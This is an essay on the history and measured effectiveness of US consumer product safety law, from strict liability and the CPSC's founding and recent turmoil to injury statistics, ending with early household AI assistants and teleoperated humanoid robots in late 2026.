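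Traynor gave several reasons for making the manufacturer pay. It could anticipate and guard against some hazards that the public could not. An injury might ruin the victim, but the manufacturer could insure against the cost and spread it over everyone who bought the product. Buyers no longer had the skill to examine products, and advertising and trademarks discouraged them from trying. Finally, the existing law was wasteful. An injured buyer could often sue the shop under their contract, and the shop could then sue its supplier, so the cost might reach the manufacturer after two or three lawsuits instead of one. None of the other judges joined his opinion.

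Contract law gave injured people another way to sue. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), Helen Henningsen was driving a ten-day-old Plymouth when something went wrong with the steering and the car hit a wall. The crash destroyed the evidence of what had failed, so she could not prove carelessness. Her husband had signed the contract, which promised only to replace defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles and ruled out any other claim. New Jersey's highest court held that the manufacturer had still implicitly promised that the car was fit to drive, and that this promise covered the buyer's family. It refused to enforce the contract's limits because nearly all American car makers used the same form and a buyer could not bargain for better terms.

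This approach still left injured users subject to contract rules that legislators had written for merchants. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), William Greenman's wife had given him a Shopsmith, a home power tool that worked as a saw, a drill and a lathe. He was turning a large piece of wood on it when the wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. His experts testified that the screws holding parts of the machine together were too weak, so normal vibration could loosen its grip on the wood. The manufacturer relied on one of the contract rules, arguing that Greenman had waited too long to notify it of a breach of warranty.

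Traynor, now writing for the whole California court, called the notice rule a trap for people who did not know about it and held that it did not apply. A manufacturer was strictly liable if it sold a product knowing that people would use it without inspecting it, and a defect then injured someone. Greenman had to show that he was using the tool as intended and that a defect he did not know about had injured him. He did not need a contract, a promise or proof of carelessness. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, included a similar rule in its summary of American law, and most states soon adopted some version of it.

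### What strict liability changed, and what it cost

Strict liability can lead a manufacturer to make safer products even where the law already required care. Suppose a company sells 100,000 lathes with weak screws, and the screws injure ten users. If each injury costs $20,000, the total is $200,000, or $2 a lathe. Better screws would cost $1 a lathe and prevent all ten injuries. If injured users can prove carelessness only a quarter of the time, the company expects to pay 50 cents a lathe and saves money by keeping the weak screws. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for all ten injuries, so it would save money by changing the screws.

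Making the company pay for injuries raises the price of its product. If nobody knows how to prevent the injuries, the company has to add about $2 to each lathe, plus the cost of lawyers, and the buyer is in effect forced to buy accident insurance. A buyer with good health insurance pays twice for some of the same protection, and a poor family may have to do without the product. But the $2 cost existed before, when ten injured people a year paid it out of their savings. The higher price at least lets buyers compare a dangerous tool with a safer one.

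Critics also warned that users would take less care if someone else had to pay, the same moral hazard that worried fire insurers. The effect is probably weak here, because hardly anyone will risk a blow to the head for the chance of compensation years later, and few people think about liability law when they switch on a lathe. Courts also usually rejected claims from people who knew about a defect and kept using the product anyway. A manufacturer is much more likely to respond to the rule, because it chooses one design for thousands of users and can work out what each choice will cost.

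The need to prove a defect also limits the rule. A bad bottle is easy to recognize because it differs from the good ones. When every copy of a product has the same dangerous design, the court has to ask what else the manufacturer could have done and what it would have cost, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless. An iron without a thermostat became defective in this sense only once a cheap, durable thermostat existed. The same difficulty arises with AI products, whose makers do not specify each action in advance.

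Fear of lawsuits could even discourage safety devices, as Cheit believed it did with the oxygen sensor for gas heaters. Lawsuits also did little about small injuries, since few lawyers would take a case over a minor burn. In its 1970 report, a federal commission on household products concluded that the courts were getting better at compensating victims but seldom led manufacturers to prevent injuries. This was an early judgment, made only seven years after *Greenman*, and the commission still recommended that all courts adopt strict liability.

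### X-rays from the television set

A lawsuit requires an injury that someone can trace to a product. In May 1967 General Electric announced that about 90,000 of its large color television sets might be giving off too much X-ray radiation. Nobody had shown that a set had made anyone ill. If a viewer developed cancer twenty years later, proving that the television had caused it would be practically impossible.

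A color set of that time used around 25,000 volts to drive electrons toward the screen. Electrons moving that fast produce X-rays when they hit something. The glass of the picture tube normally absorbed most of these X-rays. In the General Electric sets, the excess X-rays came from a smaller tube that kept the voltage steady and had too little shielding. Much of this radiation went down through the bottom of the cabinet, so a family sitting in front of the set probably received little, but a child lying on the floor beneath a set on a high shelf could have received more. Officials later found excess radiation from other companies' televisions too.

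Owners could not see, smell or feel the radiation, and a leaking set worked as well as any other. Consumers Union could measure the radiation, but not in every home. In October 1968 Congress passed the Radiation Control for Health and Safety Act, which required the federal health department to set limits for radiation from electronic products. The act also required manufacturers to notify buyers of defects and to repair the product, replace it or refund its price.

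The limit for televisions was half a milliroentgen (a unit of X-ray exposure) an hour, measured five centimeters from any part of the cabinet. The government introduced the test in stages. From January 1970, a new set had to stay below the limit with the owner's controls turned to their worst positions. From that June, the same applied to the controls that only a repairman would touch. From June 1971, the set also had to pass with the part failure that would increase radiation most. This last stage resembled the "worst treatment" tests that Underwriters' Laboratories had long used for fires, but it was mandatory.

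### The National Commission on Product Safety

Televisions were one of several products to get their own law. Congress passed one for refrigerator doors in 1956 and another for flammable clothing after sweaters caught fire and killed several young women. In 1967 it created a temporary National Commission on Product Safety to examine household products as a whole. President Lyndon Johnson appointed its seven members in March 1968. Arnold Elkind, a New York lawyer, was chairman, and the other members included a newspaper columnist and the head of Sears's testing laboratory. Elkind presented the commission's findings to senators in June 1970. The Senate Committee on Commerce's *National Commission on Product Safety* (1970) contains his testimony and parts of the final report.

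The Commission held public hearings, hired contractors to study particular products and questioned manufacturers about how they designed for safety. It found no good source of injury figures, so it tried several, including insurance claims and a survey of doctors. In one experiment, hospitals near Washington and Memphis used touch-tone telephones to send injury reports to a central data bank. The government soon developed this idea into NEISS.

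The Commission estimated that incidents connected with consumer products injured 20 million Americans a year at home, or about one person in ten. These incidents permanently disabled 110,000 people and killed 30,000, at a yearly cost that might exceed $5.5 billion. The figures included many accidents that no manufacturer could have prevented. Elkind estimated that a new law could prevent 10 to 20 percent of the injuries. At the midpoint, it would prevent 3 million injuries a year and, if the same share applied to deaths, save 4,500 lives. He expected the agency to cost $10 million a year once it was running, or about $2,200 for each life saved, not counting manufacturers' spending.

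Elkind also told the senators that Americans seemed to be in more danger at home than on the streets and highways. This was wrong for deaths, since traffic killed more than 50,000 Americans a year at the time and people spent far fewer hours on the road than at home.

The Commission also examined particular products, so its case did not depend on the national total. It named 16 kinds of product that included unreasonably hazardous models, among them color televisions, power tools, unvented gas heaters and wringer washing machines. Parents put hot-water vaporizers in children's bedrooms. These heated water to about 180 degrees Fahrenheit, and small children repeatedly tipped them over and were severely burned. Glass in sliding doors and similar places injured about 150,000 people a year, and safety glass would have prevented most of those injuries.

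Elkind said manufacturers had assumed for decades that an injured consumer must have misused the product. The Commission found that this was often untrue, and that designers could allow for much of the misuse that did happen. It agreed that some people were careless, but doubted that human behavior could be changed or old houses rebuilt quickly. It thought manufacturers could prevent more injuries with less effort than anyone else. This nearly reversed the official view of 1918, when the Bureau of Standards had put alertness ahead of rules.

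The report called the industry's own regulation "patently inadequate". Voluntary standards depended on agreement among manufacturers, which let the least responsible ones hold back the rest, and nobody could enforce the standards. Some seemed to require products only "a little better than shoddy". Consumers' representatives on the committees were often token members and did not have the votes to defeat a bad standard. Testing laboratories gave substantial protection, but they depended on the goodwill of the manufacturers who paid them.

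The Commission did not think most manufacturers were indifferent. A firm that spent money on safety could lose sales to one that did not, and firms feared that agreeing among themselves to remove a hazard could break the antitrust laws, a problem that *Radiant Burners* had made more pressing. A government rule would solve both problems. In an informal 1969 poll by Underwriters' Laboratories, more than 50 industry officials considered 14 safety functions the government might perform. They preferred a new independent agency to the existing departments for 12 of them.

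However, several industries improved their products soon after the Commission asked about them, although it had no power to make them do so. Publicity and the prospect of a law were apparently enough to prompt these changes, at least while the Commission was holding hearings.

### What the 1972 law required

President Richard Nixon signed the Consumer Product Safety Act in October 1972, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) opened the following May. Its five members were to serve fixed terms, and the president could remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress also put the agency in charge of the older laws on refrigerator doors, flammable fabrics and hazardous substances. Congress left out one of the National Commission's proposals, an official Consumer Safety Advocate who would argue the public's side before the agency.

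The law did not require the CPSC to approve products before they went on sale, as the government does with new drugs. Senator Norris Cotton had suggested doing so for electrical and mechanical appliances. Elkind replied that advance approval for such a wide range of goods would cost too much. The CPSC got other powers instead:

- It could set a mandatory standard if one was reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury. A standard could require a product to perform in a certain way or to carry warnings.
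- It could ban a product if no feasible standard would protect the public.
- It could order a company to warn the public about a product with a dangerous defect, and to repair it, replace it or refund the price.
- It could ask a court to act at once against an imminent danger.

Manufacturers, importers, distributors and shops also had to tell the CPSC immediately if they learned of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Under the agency's rules, a company generally has 24 hours to report once it has such information, and up to ten working days to investigate if it is unsure. In 1990 Congress also required manufacturers to report if three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same model end in settlements or in judgments for the plaintiffs within a two-year period.

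The older safeguards had let manufacturers keep safety problems to themselves, and a manufacturer was often the first to receive several similar complaints. The duty to report required manufacturers to share those complaints. Because they had an incentive to decide that a problem was not serious enough to report, Congress backed the duty with fines.

Recalls could reach products people already owned, which new standards and wiring codes could not. In February 1974, the CPSC warned owners of about 3,000 clothes dryers, sold over the previous four months, that a faulty timer might give them a fatal shock (CPSC, 1974). White-Westinghouse later agreed to modify 17,508 refrigerators because a misplaced heating wire could touch the cabinet and electrify it (CPSC, *Refrigerator Repair Program Announced*). The repair was free, but owners had to hear about it and call to get it.

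### Why Congress went back to voluntary standards

Mandatory standards came slowly. The 1972 law required the CPSC to invite outsiders to write each standard, then review their work and defend it in court. By June 1977, four years after it opened, the agency had issued only three standards under that law, for swimming pool slides, matchbooks and the glass used in doors. At that rate, the CPSC would have needed more than 450 years to cover the roughly 350 product categories that the National Commission had listed as having little or no regulation, though many did not need a federal standard.

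A later government standard required the blade of a walk-behind lawn mower to stop within three seconds after the user let go of the handle. Rotary mowers had been injuring an estimated 140,000 people a year, many of whom lost fingers or toes. Manufacturers complained about the cost, and one challenged the rule in court.

President Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 promising to reduce regulation. His budget director, David Stockman, wanted to end the CPSC's independence and move it into the Department of Commerce, according to the encyclopedia entry *United States Consumer Product Safety Commission*. Congress kept the agency but cut its budget and changed its law. The CPSC now had to rely on a voluntary standard whenever that standard would adequately reduce the risk and most manufacturers were likely to follow it. Before issuing a mandatory standard, it had to invite industry to propose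 a voluntary alternative, show that the rule's benefits bore a reasonable relationship to its costs, and choose the least burdensome rule that would work.

A reasonable argument for this was that committees of engineers already existed, knew the products and could revise a standard without years of legal procedure. A small agency could also deal with more hazards if it did not have to write every rule itself. But Congress was relying on the same committees that the National Commission had called inadequate eleven years earlier, and the new requirements gave a reluctant industry more ways to delay.

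Household appliances provide evidence for both voluntary standards and federal rules. The voluntary standard for hair dryers worked without a federal rule, but the gas industry might never have required the oxygen sensor without a federal rule. In both cases, a federal agency had studied the injuries and could have imposed a rule if the committee had refused. Voluntary standards therefore seem to work best when the agency behind them is strong enough for industry to take it seriously.

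Congress strengthened the CPSC again in 2008, after repeated recalls of imported toys. It required independent laboratory testing of children's products, raised the maximum fine for a related series of violations to $15 million and set up a public database of complaints. It also banned the sale of recalled products.

### The Commission in late 2026

The CPSC still has these powers, but it has lost much of its independence. President Donald Trump fired its three Democratic commissioners in May 2025, and a federal judge briefly reinstated them. Another commissioner left that August, and for about a year Peter Feldman alone ran an agency that Congress had designed for five commissioners. Before the departure, the two had voted to delegate almost all of the agency's authority to its chairman. Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* notes that no court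 had ruled on whether this was legal.

An appeals court upheld the firings in September 2026, Bicycle Retailer and Industry News reported in *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026). The judge closed the case on November 30, citing that decision and a June Supreme Court ruling that let the president fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, according to the same publication's *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026). The National Commission had wanted presidents to be able to remove members only for cause, so that members could withstand pressure, but that protection no longer exists.

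The agency has enough members to hold votes again. CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) announced on September 8 that Karen Sessions and Brien Lorenze had joined Feldman, the acting chairman. Feldman's term ended in October, but the law lets him stay up to another year.

People close to CPSC disagree about how well it is working. In Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026), former employees fear that more than a year of cuts has left it weaker than ever. CBS News' *A mom pushed for a toy regulation after her baby died* quotes similar warnings from two former commissioners. The mother, Trista Hamsmith, began campaigning after her 18-month-old daughter swallowed a button battery from a remote control and died, but the toy regulation she asked for has not moved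 forward. In October, by contrast, CPSC publicized its inspector general's report recognizing improvements in the agency's leadership and management. Former officials may have grievances, and an agency chooses which praise to publicize. Both accounts could also be true, since a better-managed agency could still be too small for its work.

The administration's budget for 2027 proposed moving the CPSC's functions into the Department of Health and Human Services, with $135 million and 459 employees. According to Consumer Federation of America (2026), this would cut the agency's funding by 10 percent from its 2025 level and its staff by 14 percent. The federation joined Consumer Reports and more than a hundred other groups in asking Congress to keep the agency independent. The National Commission had argued in 1970 that a safety program inside a large department would lose the competition for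 money and attention.

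## Checking whether the standards reduced injuries

Far fewer Americans die from electric shocks at home than in the 1980s, but this alone does not show that safety standards caused the decline, because medicine, houses and habits changed along with the machines. To credit a standard, we have to estimate how many people would have been hurt without it. The hair dryer study did this by accounting for the ground-fault interrupters that were being installed in bathrooms in the same years.

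### Electrocutions since 1985

The table combines CPSC estimates for 1985 to 1995 with later ones from *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* (Hanway, Massie and Seebruck, 2023). In 1985, shocks involving a consumer product killed 340 people in the United States, which had a population of about 238 million. That is a rate of 1.4 deaths per million people. By 2020 the rate was 80 percent lower.

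| Year | All electrocutions | Involving consumer products | Product deaths per million people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | 810 | 340 | 1.4 |
| 1990 | 670 | 270 | 1.1 |
| 1995 | 560 | 230 | 0.9 |
| 2011 | 310 | 60 | 0.18 |
| 2015 | 226 | 60 | 0.18 |
| 2018 | 322 | 110 | 0.35 |
| 2020 | 281 | 90 | 0.28 |

Changes in counting may explain part of the fall. Products accounted for about 40 percent of all electrocutions from 1985 to 1995, but only about a fifth in 2011. Either products became safer much faster than everything else, or CPSC began to classify fewer deaths as product-related. How it classifies deaths affects its estimates. CPSC first estimated 40 deaths a year for 2011 to 2013, leaving out death certificates that did not mention a product. Hanway and colleagues reclassified many of these as unknown, which raised the estimates for those three years to 60, 50 and 70. The rate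 of all electrocutions does not depend on deciding whether a product was involved, and it fell from 3.4 per million people in 1985 to about 0.85 in 2020.

Between 1985 and 1995, electrocutions involving consumer products fell by 32 percent, and all other electrocutions fell by 30 percent. The second group includes deaths at work and from power lines, which safer household appliances could not have prevented. If appliance standards had been the main cause, product deaths should have fallen noticeably more than the others. But workplaces were also getting safety rules and circuit interrupters, so deaths in the two groups may have fallen for similar reasons.

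Many of the recent deaths also have little to do with how safely a manufacturer built an appliance. Of the 410 product electrocutions reported to CPSC for 2011 to 2020, 61 involved ladders, poles or antennas, which had probably touched power lines. Another 65 came from fractal wood burning, a craft in which people use high voltage to burn branching patterns into wood. They often use parts from a microwave oven, and a standard for ovens can do little to protect someone who takes one apart. Without those 65 deaths, the reported total would have risen only from about 33 a year in 2011–2017 to 37 a year in 2018–2020.

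### Electrical fires at home

Electrical fires have declined more slowly. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Residential Building Electrical Fires* (2008) estimated that there were 28,300 electrical fires in homes and 360 resulting deaths a year. The agency's later estimates were 25,900 fires a year for 2009–2011 (U.S. Fire Administration, 2014) and 24,000 for 2014–2016 (U.S. Fire Administration, 2018), a drop from about 220 to 190 per million households in five years. NFPA (2017) attributed about 400 deaths a year in 2010–2014 to home fires involving wiring and lighting equipment, several times the number of product electrocutions.

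This series is hard to extend back to the early electric irons. Around 1920 the fire underwriters blamed small electric devices for 30,000 fires a year. About 8 million homes had electricity then, so the rate was about 3,600 fires per million wired homes, 19 times the recent figure for all electrical causes. But the underwriters counted insurance claims, while the recent figures come from fire departments, which never hear about most small fires. The risk has therefore probably fallen a good deal, but by much less than a factor of 19.

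Deaths from fires of all kinds fell from 34.4 per million people in 1977 to 10.2 in 2015. Bingham (2019), in *Flatlining*, attributes most of the decline to smoke detectors and to fewer people smoking. Any study has to remove those effects before crediting appliance standards with a fall in fire deaths.

More recent figures cover only part of the problem. Public Interest Network's *Safe at Home 2025* (2025) counted 305 recall announcements in 2024, for products of all kinds, and 568 reports of fires, explosions or similar events connected with them. The national total must be far higher, because most fires never lead to a recall. Some fires start in a house's wiring, which appliance testing does not cover. The National Bureau of Standards (1983) studied 110 electrical fires in ten cities and drew attention to extensions of the wiring and loose connections behind outlets.

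### Cigarette lighters

Disposable cigarette lighters offered a much better chance to isolate the effect of one standard. In the late 1980s, children under five who played with lighters started about 5,900 home fires a year, which killed 170 people. From July 1994, a CPSC standard required new disposable lighters to be difficult for children under five to operate. Manufacturers had to test lighters without fuel on groups of children aged 42 to 51 months, and a design passed only if at least 85 percent of the children could not operate it.

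*Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard for child resistant cigarette lighters* (Smith, Greene and Singh, 2002) compared fires started by children under five with fires started by older children. The standard, which took effect in 1994, was meant to stop only the under-fives, while smoke alarms should have affected fires started by both groups about equally. A simple comparison of fires before and after 1994 would have credited the standard with reductions caused by smoke alarms and the decline in smoking.

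In fire reports from 1985–87, children under five started 80 cigarette-lighter fires and older children started 33. In 1997–99, the numbers were 144 and 154. CPSC collected the two sets of reports differently, so only the split by age can be compared. If the ratio had stayed the same, 154 fires by older children would have meant about 373 by younger ones. The actual number, 144, was 39 percent of that. Smith and colleagues adjusted for changes in the number of children of each age and got 42 percent, which means the standard cut fires started by children under five by 58 percent.

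The study then applied this result to national figures. In 1998, children under five started about 2,400 cigarette-lighter fires, which killed 70 people. The study estimated that without the standard there would have been about 5,700 fires and 170 deaths. That difference of about 100 deaths matched CPSC's prediction of how many the standard would prevent each year. The match was partly luck, since the study's margin of error runs from about 40 to 230 deaths prevented.

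Smith and her colleagues worked for CPSC, so they were judging their own agency's rule. They also had to assume that nothing else had changed the balance between younger and older children. The 1994 standard did not cover the multipurpose lighters used for grills and fireplaces, and these might have changed that balance. Children under five started about 800 fires with them in 1998. Even if each of those had replaced a cigarette-lighter fire, the standard would still have prevented about 2,500 fires.

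Disposable lighters last only two or three months, which helped the researchers because nearly all the lighters in American homes should have been new ones by 1998.

### Old refrigerators and cribs

Kraus's *Effectiveness of Measures to Prevent Unintentional Deaths of Infants and Children* used California death certificates from 1960 to 1981 to identify 84 children who had suffocated in refrigerators or freezers. From October 1958, new refrigerators had to open from the inside, but refrigerators from the 1950s lasted about 15 years, so older ones could remain in use into the early 1970s. The death rate rose in 1966–68 and declined steadily only after that. Someone who evaluated the law in 1968 would probably have concluded that it had failed.

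The later decline had several possible causes. California had made it illegal to throw away a refrigerator without removing its door or latch, and officials may have begun to enforce this more strictly. Parents may also have watched their children more closely. Kraus could not separate these effects, but found that none of the refrigerators involved in deaths from 1972 to 1981 was made after the federal requirement. This is better evidence that the requirement worked than the falling rate is. People had begun to discard the newer models by then, and an informal survey of a Los Angeles County dump in 1983 found several. If the new doors had been no safer, some of the newer models should have been involved in the deaths.

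Children kept dying for decades in appliances with the old latches. CPSC had recorded 96 deaths from refrigerator entrapment since 1973, and eight children died in 1983 alone, 25 years after the requirement took effect. In October 2000, CPSC and the manufacturers were still trying to reach the owners of up to 9 million old chest freezers (CPSC, 2000).

Kraus found no significant fall in the number of babies who strangled after getting caught between a crib's mattress and frame after CPSC set design rules for cribs in 1973. The agency later claimed that the rules had reduced crib injuries and deaths by 40 percent. California had 126 of these deaths in 22 years, or fewer than six a year. Chance alone would often change the yearly count by two or three, about as much as a 40 percent fall would, so one or two years of figures could not have shown whether the rules worked. A 40 percent fall would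 probably have been visible over the eight years that Kraus could observe. But families hand cribs down, and some newer designs had new hazards, so the rules may have helped later or by less than the agency claimed.

### Mattresses, mowers and interrupters

Manufacturers sometimes change their designs before a rule takes effect. Petty (1991), in *Regulation vs. the Market*, cites a study of the federal mattress flammability standard, which found that the large manufacturers had already made their mattresses harder to burn by the deadline. The rule then mostly drove small firms out of business. A comparison of mattresses sold just before and just after the deadline would therefore show little benefit. The rule may have been unnecessary, or the large firms may have acted because they knew it was coming. The government had been considering the rule for some time, so the timing doesn't show which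 explanation is right.

CPSC's *Vote For Safety Standard for Walk Behind Power Lawn Mowers* forecast that the agency's blade-stopping rule would prevent about 60,000 of 77,000 blade injuries a year. CPSC's *Lawn Mower Safety* reported 37,000 hospital-treated injuries from walk-behind mowers in 1986, four years after the rule took effect. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only contact with the blade and the second includes other injuries, such as those from stones the mower throws. CPSC's *Power Lawn Mowers* gives an average of 35,000 hospital-treated injuries a year for 2013–2015. Since the population had grown by a third since 1986, the rate fell from about 154 to 109 per million people. The replacement of old mowers with ones that met the rule could explain this fall, but some people may also have switched to riding mowers or hired a gardener. The rule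 may well have reduced injuries, but these figures cannot confirm the forecast.

The effect of ground-fault interrupters is even harder to isolate. Builders added them one room at a time, mostly in new houses, while manufacturers were double-insulating tools and putting protective plugs on hair dryers. Laboratory tests leave little doubt that an interrupter can save a life, but they don't measure how many lives interrupters have saved. CPSC's 1989 estimate of 200 a year would have been two-thirds of that year's product electrocutions. Annual deaths later fell by more than 200, so the estimate is possible, though other changes must account for some of the decline. A fairer test would compare shocks in bathrooms and kitchens built just before and just after the Code required interrupters there, much as the lighter study compared children just below and above an age limit.

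### Viscusi's test of the Commission

The economist W. Kip Viscusi asked whether CPSC had reduced accidents overall. An earlier study by the Consumer Federation of America had found that household accident deaths fell by 13 percent in the nine years before the agency opened and by 27 percent in the nine years after. The study credited the agency without accounting for other changes.

Viscusi used national home accident rates from 1933 to 1981, and again from 1949 to 1981. As Petty describes it, the model was roughly this:

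accident rate = a + b × last year's rate + c × consumption per person + d × share of people under five + e × CPSC

The last variable was 0 before 1973 and 1 from then on. The equation used the previous year's rate to account for the existing trend and consumption to account for people getting richer. It also accounted for small children, who were more likely to have accidents. The number *e* therefore measured any extra change after the agency opened. The largest estimated reduction was 4 percent, which was not statistically significant. Viscusi's *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* concludes that any benefit was "too small to estimate reliably".

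Zick, Mayer and Snow (1986), in *Does the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission make a difference?*, objected that safety improves gradually as people replace old products, so they represented the CPSC with a variable that rose from 1 in 1973 to 10 in 1982. They used home death rates from ten randomly chosen states and controlled for income, unemployment and the shares of children and old people. They estimated that the agency had saved 17,941 lives in ten years, equal to about 7 percent of deaths from home accidents.

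This figure is probably too high. A variable that rises every year also captures the effect of anything else that improved steadily over the decade, such as the spread of smoke alarms. The figure also implies about 1,800 lives saved a year. CPSC expected its 1993 lighter standard to save about 100 a year, and its chairman thought that standard could save more lives than any other in the agency's history. Recalls and pressure on manufacturers would have to account for nearly all the remaining lives saved.

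But Viscusi's result does not show that CPSC failed. Zick and colleagues' figures imply about 25,000 home accident deaths a year, so even a 4 percent reduction would have saved about 1,000 lives a year. The 100 deaths that the standard for cigarette lighters prevented in 1998 would be 0.4 percent of that total, too few for a study of all home accidents to detect. CPSC could also do little about many of those accidents, such as falls on stairs.

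Studies of single products avoid this problem. Magat and Moore's *Consumer Product Safety Regulation in the United States and the United Kingdom* found small but statistically significant falls in bicycle accidents as more of the bicycles in use met each country's safety rules. Similar studies had not found an effect, and Magat and Moore thought theirs did because it looked at one specific standard. The published version (Magat and Moore 1996) reported a larger effect in the United States than in Britain.

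*Why Regulate Consumer Product Safety*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that there is no reliable public evidence that any CPSC policy has saved a life. The study of lighters contradicts this. Viscusi's *Safety at Any Price* argues more mildly that health and safety regulation has largely failed to fulfill its early promise, but that many of the promises were never feasible. Elkind's forecast that a new law would prevent 10 to 20 percent of product injuries seems to have been one of those infeasible promises.

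A standard that reduces injuries may still not be worth its cost. In 1973 the economist Walter Oi argued that sensible buyers want to minimize the cost of accidents plus the cost of preventing them, and may reasonably choose a cheaper, riskier product. The lighter standard is probably worth its cost. Smith and colleagues valued its benefits in 1998 at $566.8 million, counting $5 million for each death prevented. That is over a dollar for each of the roughly 488 million disposable lighters Americans had been buying a year. Oi's argument is also weaker here because the toddlers who started the fires had not chosen the lighters.

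### Safety caps and careless parents

Viscusi also argued that safety devices can make people less careful. From 1972, federal rules required child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. Viscusi found that poisonings from products with the caps fell no faster than before, while poisonings from related products without them increased. According to a passage quoted in Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, poisonings from painkillers among children under five rose from 1.1 per 1,000 in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980, and growing sales did not explain all the increase. Viscusi called this a "lulling effect". Parents left stiff caps off the bottles, or trusted the caps and stopped putting medicines out of reach.

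The poisoning rates do not show what parents did, and Viscusi acknowledged that other habits may have changed in the 1970s. Unlike the poisoning rates, deaths fell. CDC, the federal public health agency, reported that aspirin and its substitutes killed 58 children under five in 1970 and 18 in 1978. CPSC puts all fatal poisonings of children under five at 216 in 1972 and about 31 a year in 2011–2013.

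These figures do not refute Viscusi, because deaths might have fallen even without the caps as doctors got better at treating poisoning. But the caps could have reduced deaths even if more children swallowed pills, for instance if children who had to struggle with a cap got fewer pills out. Viscusi's measure would have missed that benefit.

The lighter study gives some idea of how much people can undermine a safety device. Investigators collected 59 child-resistant lighters from fires that small children had started, and someone had disabled the mechanism on 13 of them. The standard still cut such fires by more than half.

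## Home AI agents: recorded harms and existing rules

The behavior of the lighters, mowers and hair dryers in those studies was set at the factory. A home AI agent uses an AI model to choose some of its actions, so the same request can lead to different actions on different days. Such agents are already common in homes as software, but robots with arms and legs are still very rare there.

### What is in homes in late 2026

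Voice assistants are the most common AI agents in the home. In February 2025 Amazon said it had sold more than 600 million devices with its assistant, Alexa. It also announced Alexa+, a version built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Alexa+ can carry out multi-step tasks, such as finding and booking a repairman, and is free to American members of Amazon's Prime program. In October 2025 Google began moving its home speakers to its own AI model, Gemini. Depending on what a family connects, these assistants can unlock a door, heat an oven or spend money from a stored account.

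AI toys send a child's words to a language model and speak the reply. One of them, FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, cost $99. Robot vacuum cleaners are much more common. The research firm IDC counted 20.6 million shipped worldwide in 2024. Most do little more than clean and steer around furniture, but in 2025 the Chinese maker Roborock began selling one for $2,599 with a folding arm that can pick up a sock.

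Humanoid robots are rare by comparison. Manufacturers shipped roughly 13,000 worldwide in 2025, according to eWeek's *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year*. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate of 16,500 for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Both figures cover humanoids for all uses, mostly research, display and early factory work.

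The best-known household model is NEO, from 1X, a company founded in Norway that now builds its robots in California. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) listed it at $20,000, or $499 a month. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), customers booked 10,000 within five days. Each booking required a deposit of only $200, as Oitzman noted in The Robot Report. The deposits would total $2 million, compared with $200 million for the robots at full price, so the bookings are weak evidence of eventual sales. In April 2026, 1X was giving priority to its own staff, who were testing NEOs at home, and promised the first customer deliveries before the end of the year. No confirmed delivery to a customer had been reported by early December.

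UBTech Robotics launched the U1, a companion robot with silicone skin, in China in June 2026. Prices range from 119,800 yuan (about $17,650) for a partial body to 990,000 yuan, according to *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China* (Chang, 2026). *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (China Daily, 2026) puts pre-orders at 13,361, more than ten times the number of full-size humanoids the company sold in 2025, with deliveries due to start in September. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, now expects customer deliveries of the Optimus robot to be delayed until late 2027 because of problems with its hands, durability and AI, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026).

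### How much of the work people do by remote control

Owners can schedule a 1X employee to guide NEO through any chore it cannot do on its own. The Russian technology magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) recounts a day that the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern spent with the robot around the time of its launch. An operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot as it loaded forks into a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and fetched water from the refrigerator. When hosts of a New York Times podcast tried the robot, it lost its balance and could not pick an object up from the floor.

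NEO has probably improved since then, but 1X has continued to use remote control. In July 2026 the company showed new hands that could change a light bulb and pick grapes. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), citing an interview in Wired, reports that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or were steering them live.

The first robots cleaning strangers' homes also have human operators. In July, Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, began offering selected applicants visits at $30 an hour. ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) quotes Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, as saying that vacuuming is "working pretty well already" and that wiping a kitchen counter is "pretty doable". Koch also said that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid on its own. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*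 (Maxam, 2026) reports that by December the company was also inviting households in Los Angeles. It usually sends two robots, each with an operator who decides when to let it work alone. If the $30 covers both robots, that leaves $15 an hour for each operator, before the cost of the machines and the minivan that brings them. The company is probably losing money on the visits to learn from them.

Ken Goldberg, a robotics engineer at Berkeley, told ABC News that he would be very surprised if the robots could do anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house.

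An operator who sees that a pan is hot or that a toddler has wandered in can stop the robot. That should make the early robots safer, but it also makes their accident record a poor guide to the safety of later robots, in which software will replace the operators.

Remote control also lets a stranger see inside the house. According to Компьютерра, a 1X operator can connect only with the owner's permission and at the agreed time. Owners can blur people in the picture and close off rooms, and a ring on the robot's head lights up during a session. The company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that 1X cannot improve the product without customers' data.

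### Physical injury

No report of a household humanoid injuring someone had surfaced by early December 2026, but so few were in use that this offers little reassurance. If 1,000 of them each spent a month in a home without hurting anyone, the true rate could still, statistically, be as high as three injuries per 1,000 robot-months, or one for every 28 years of owning a robot.

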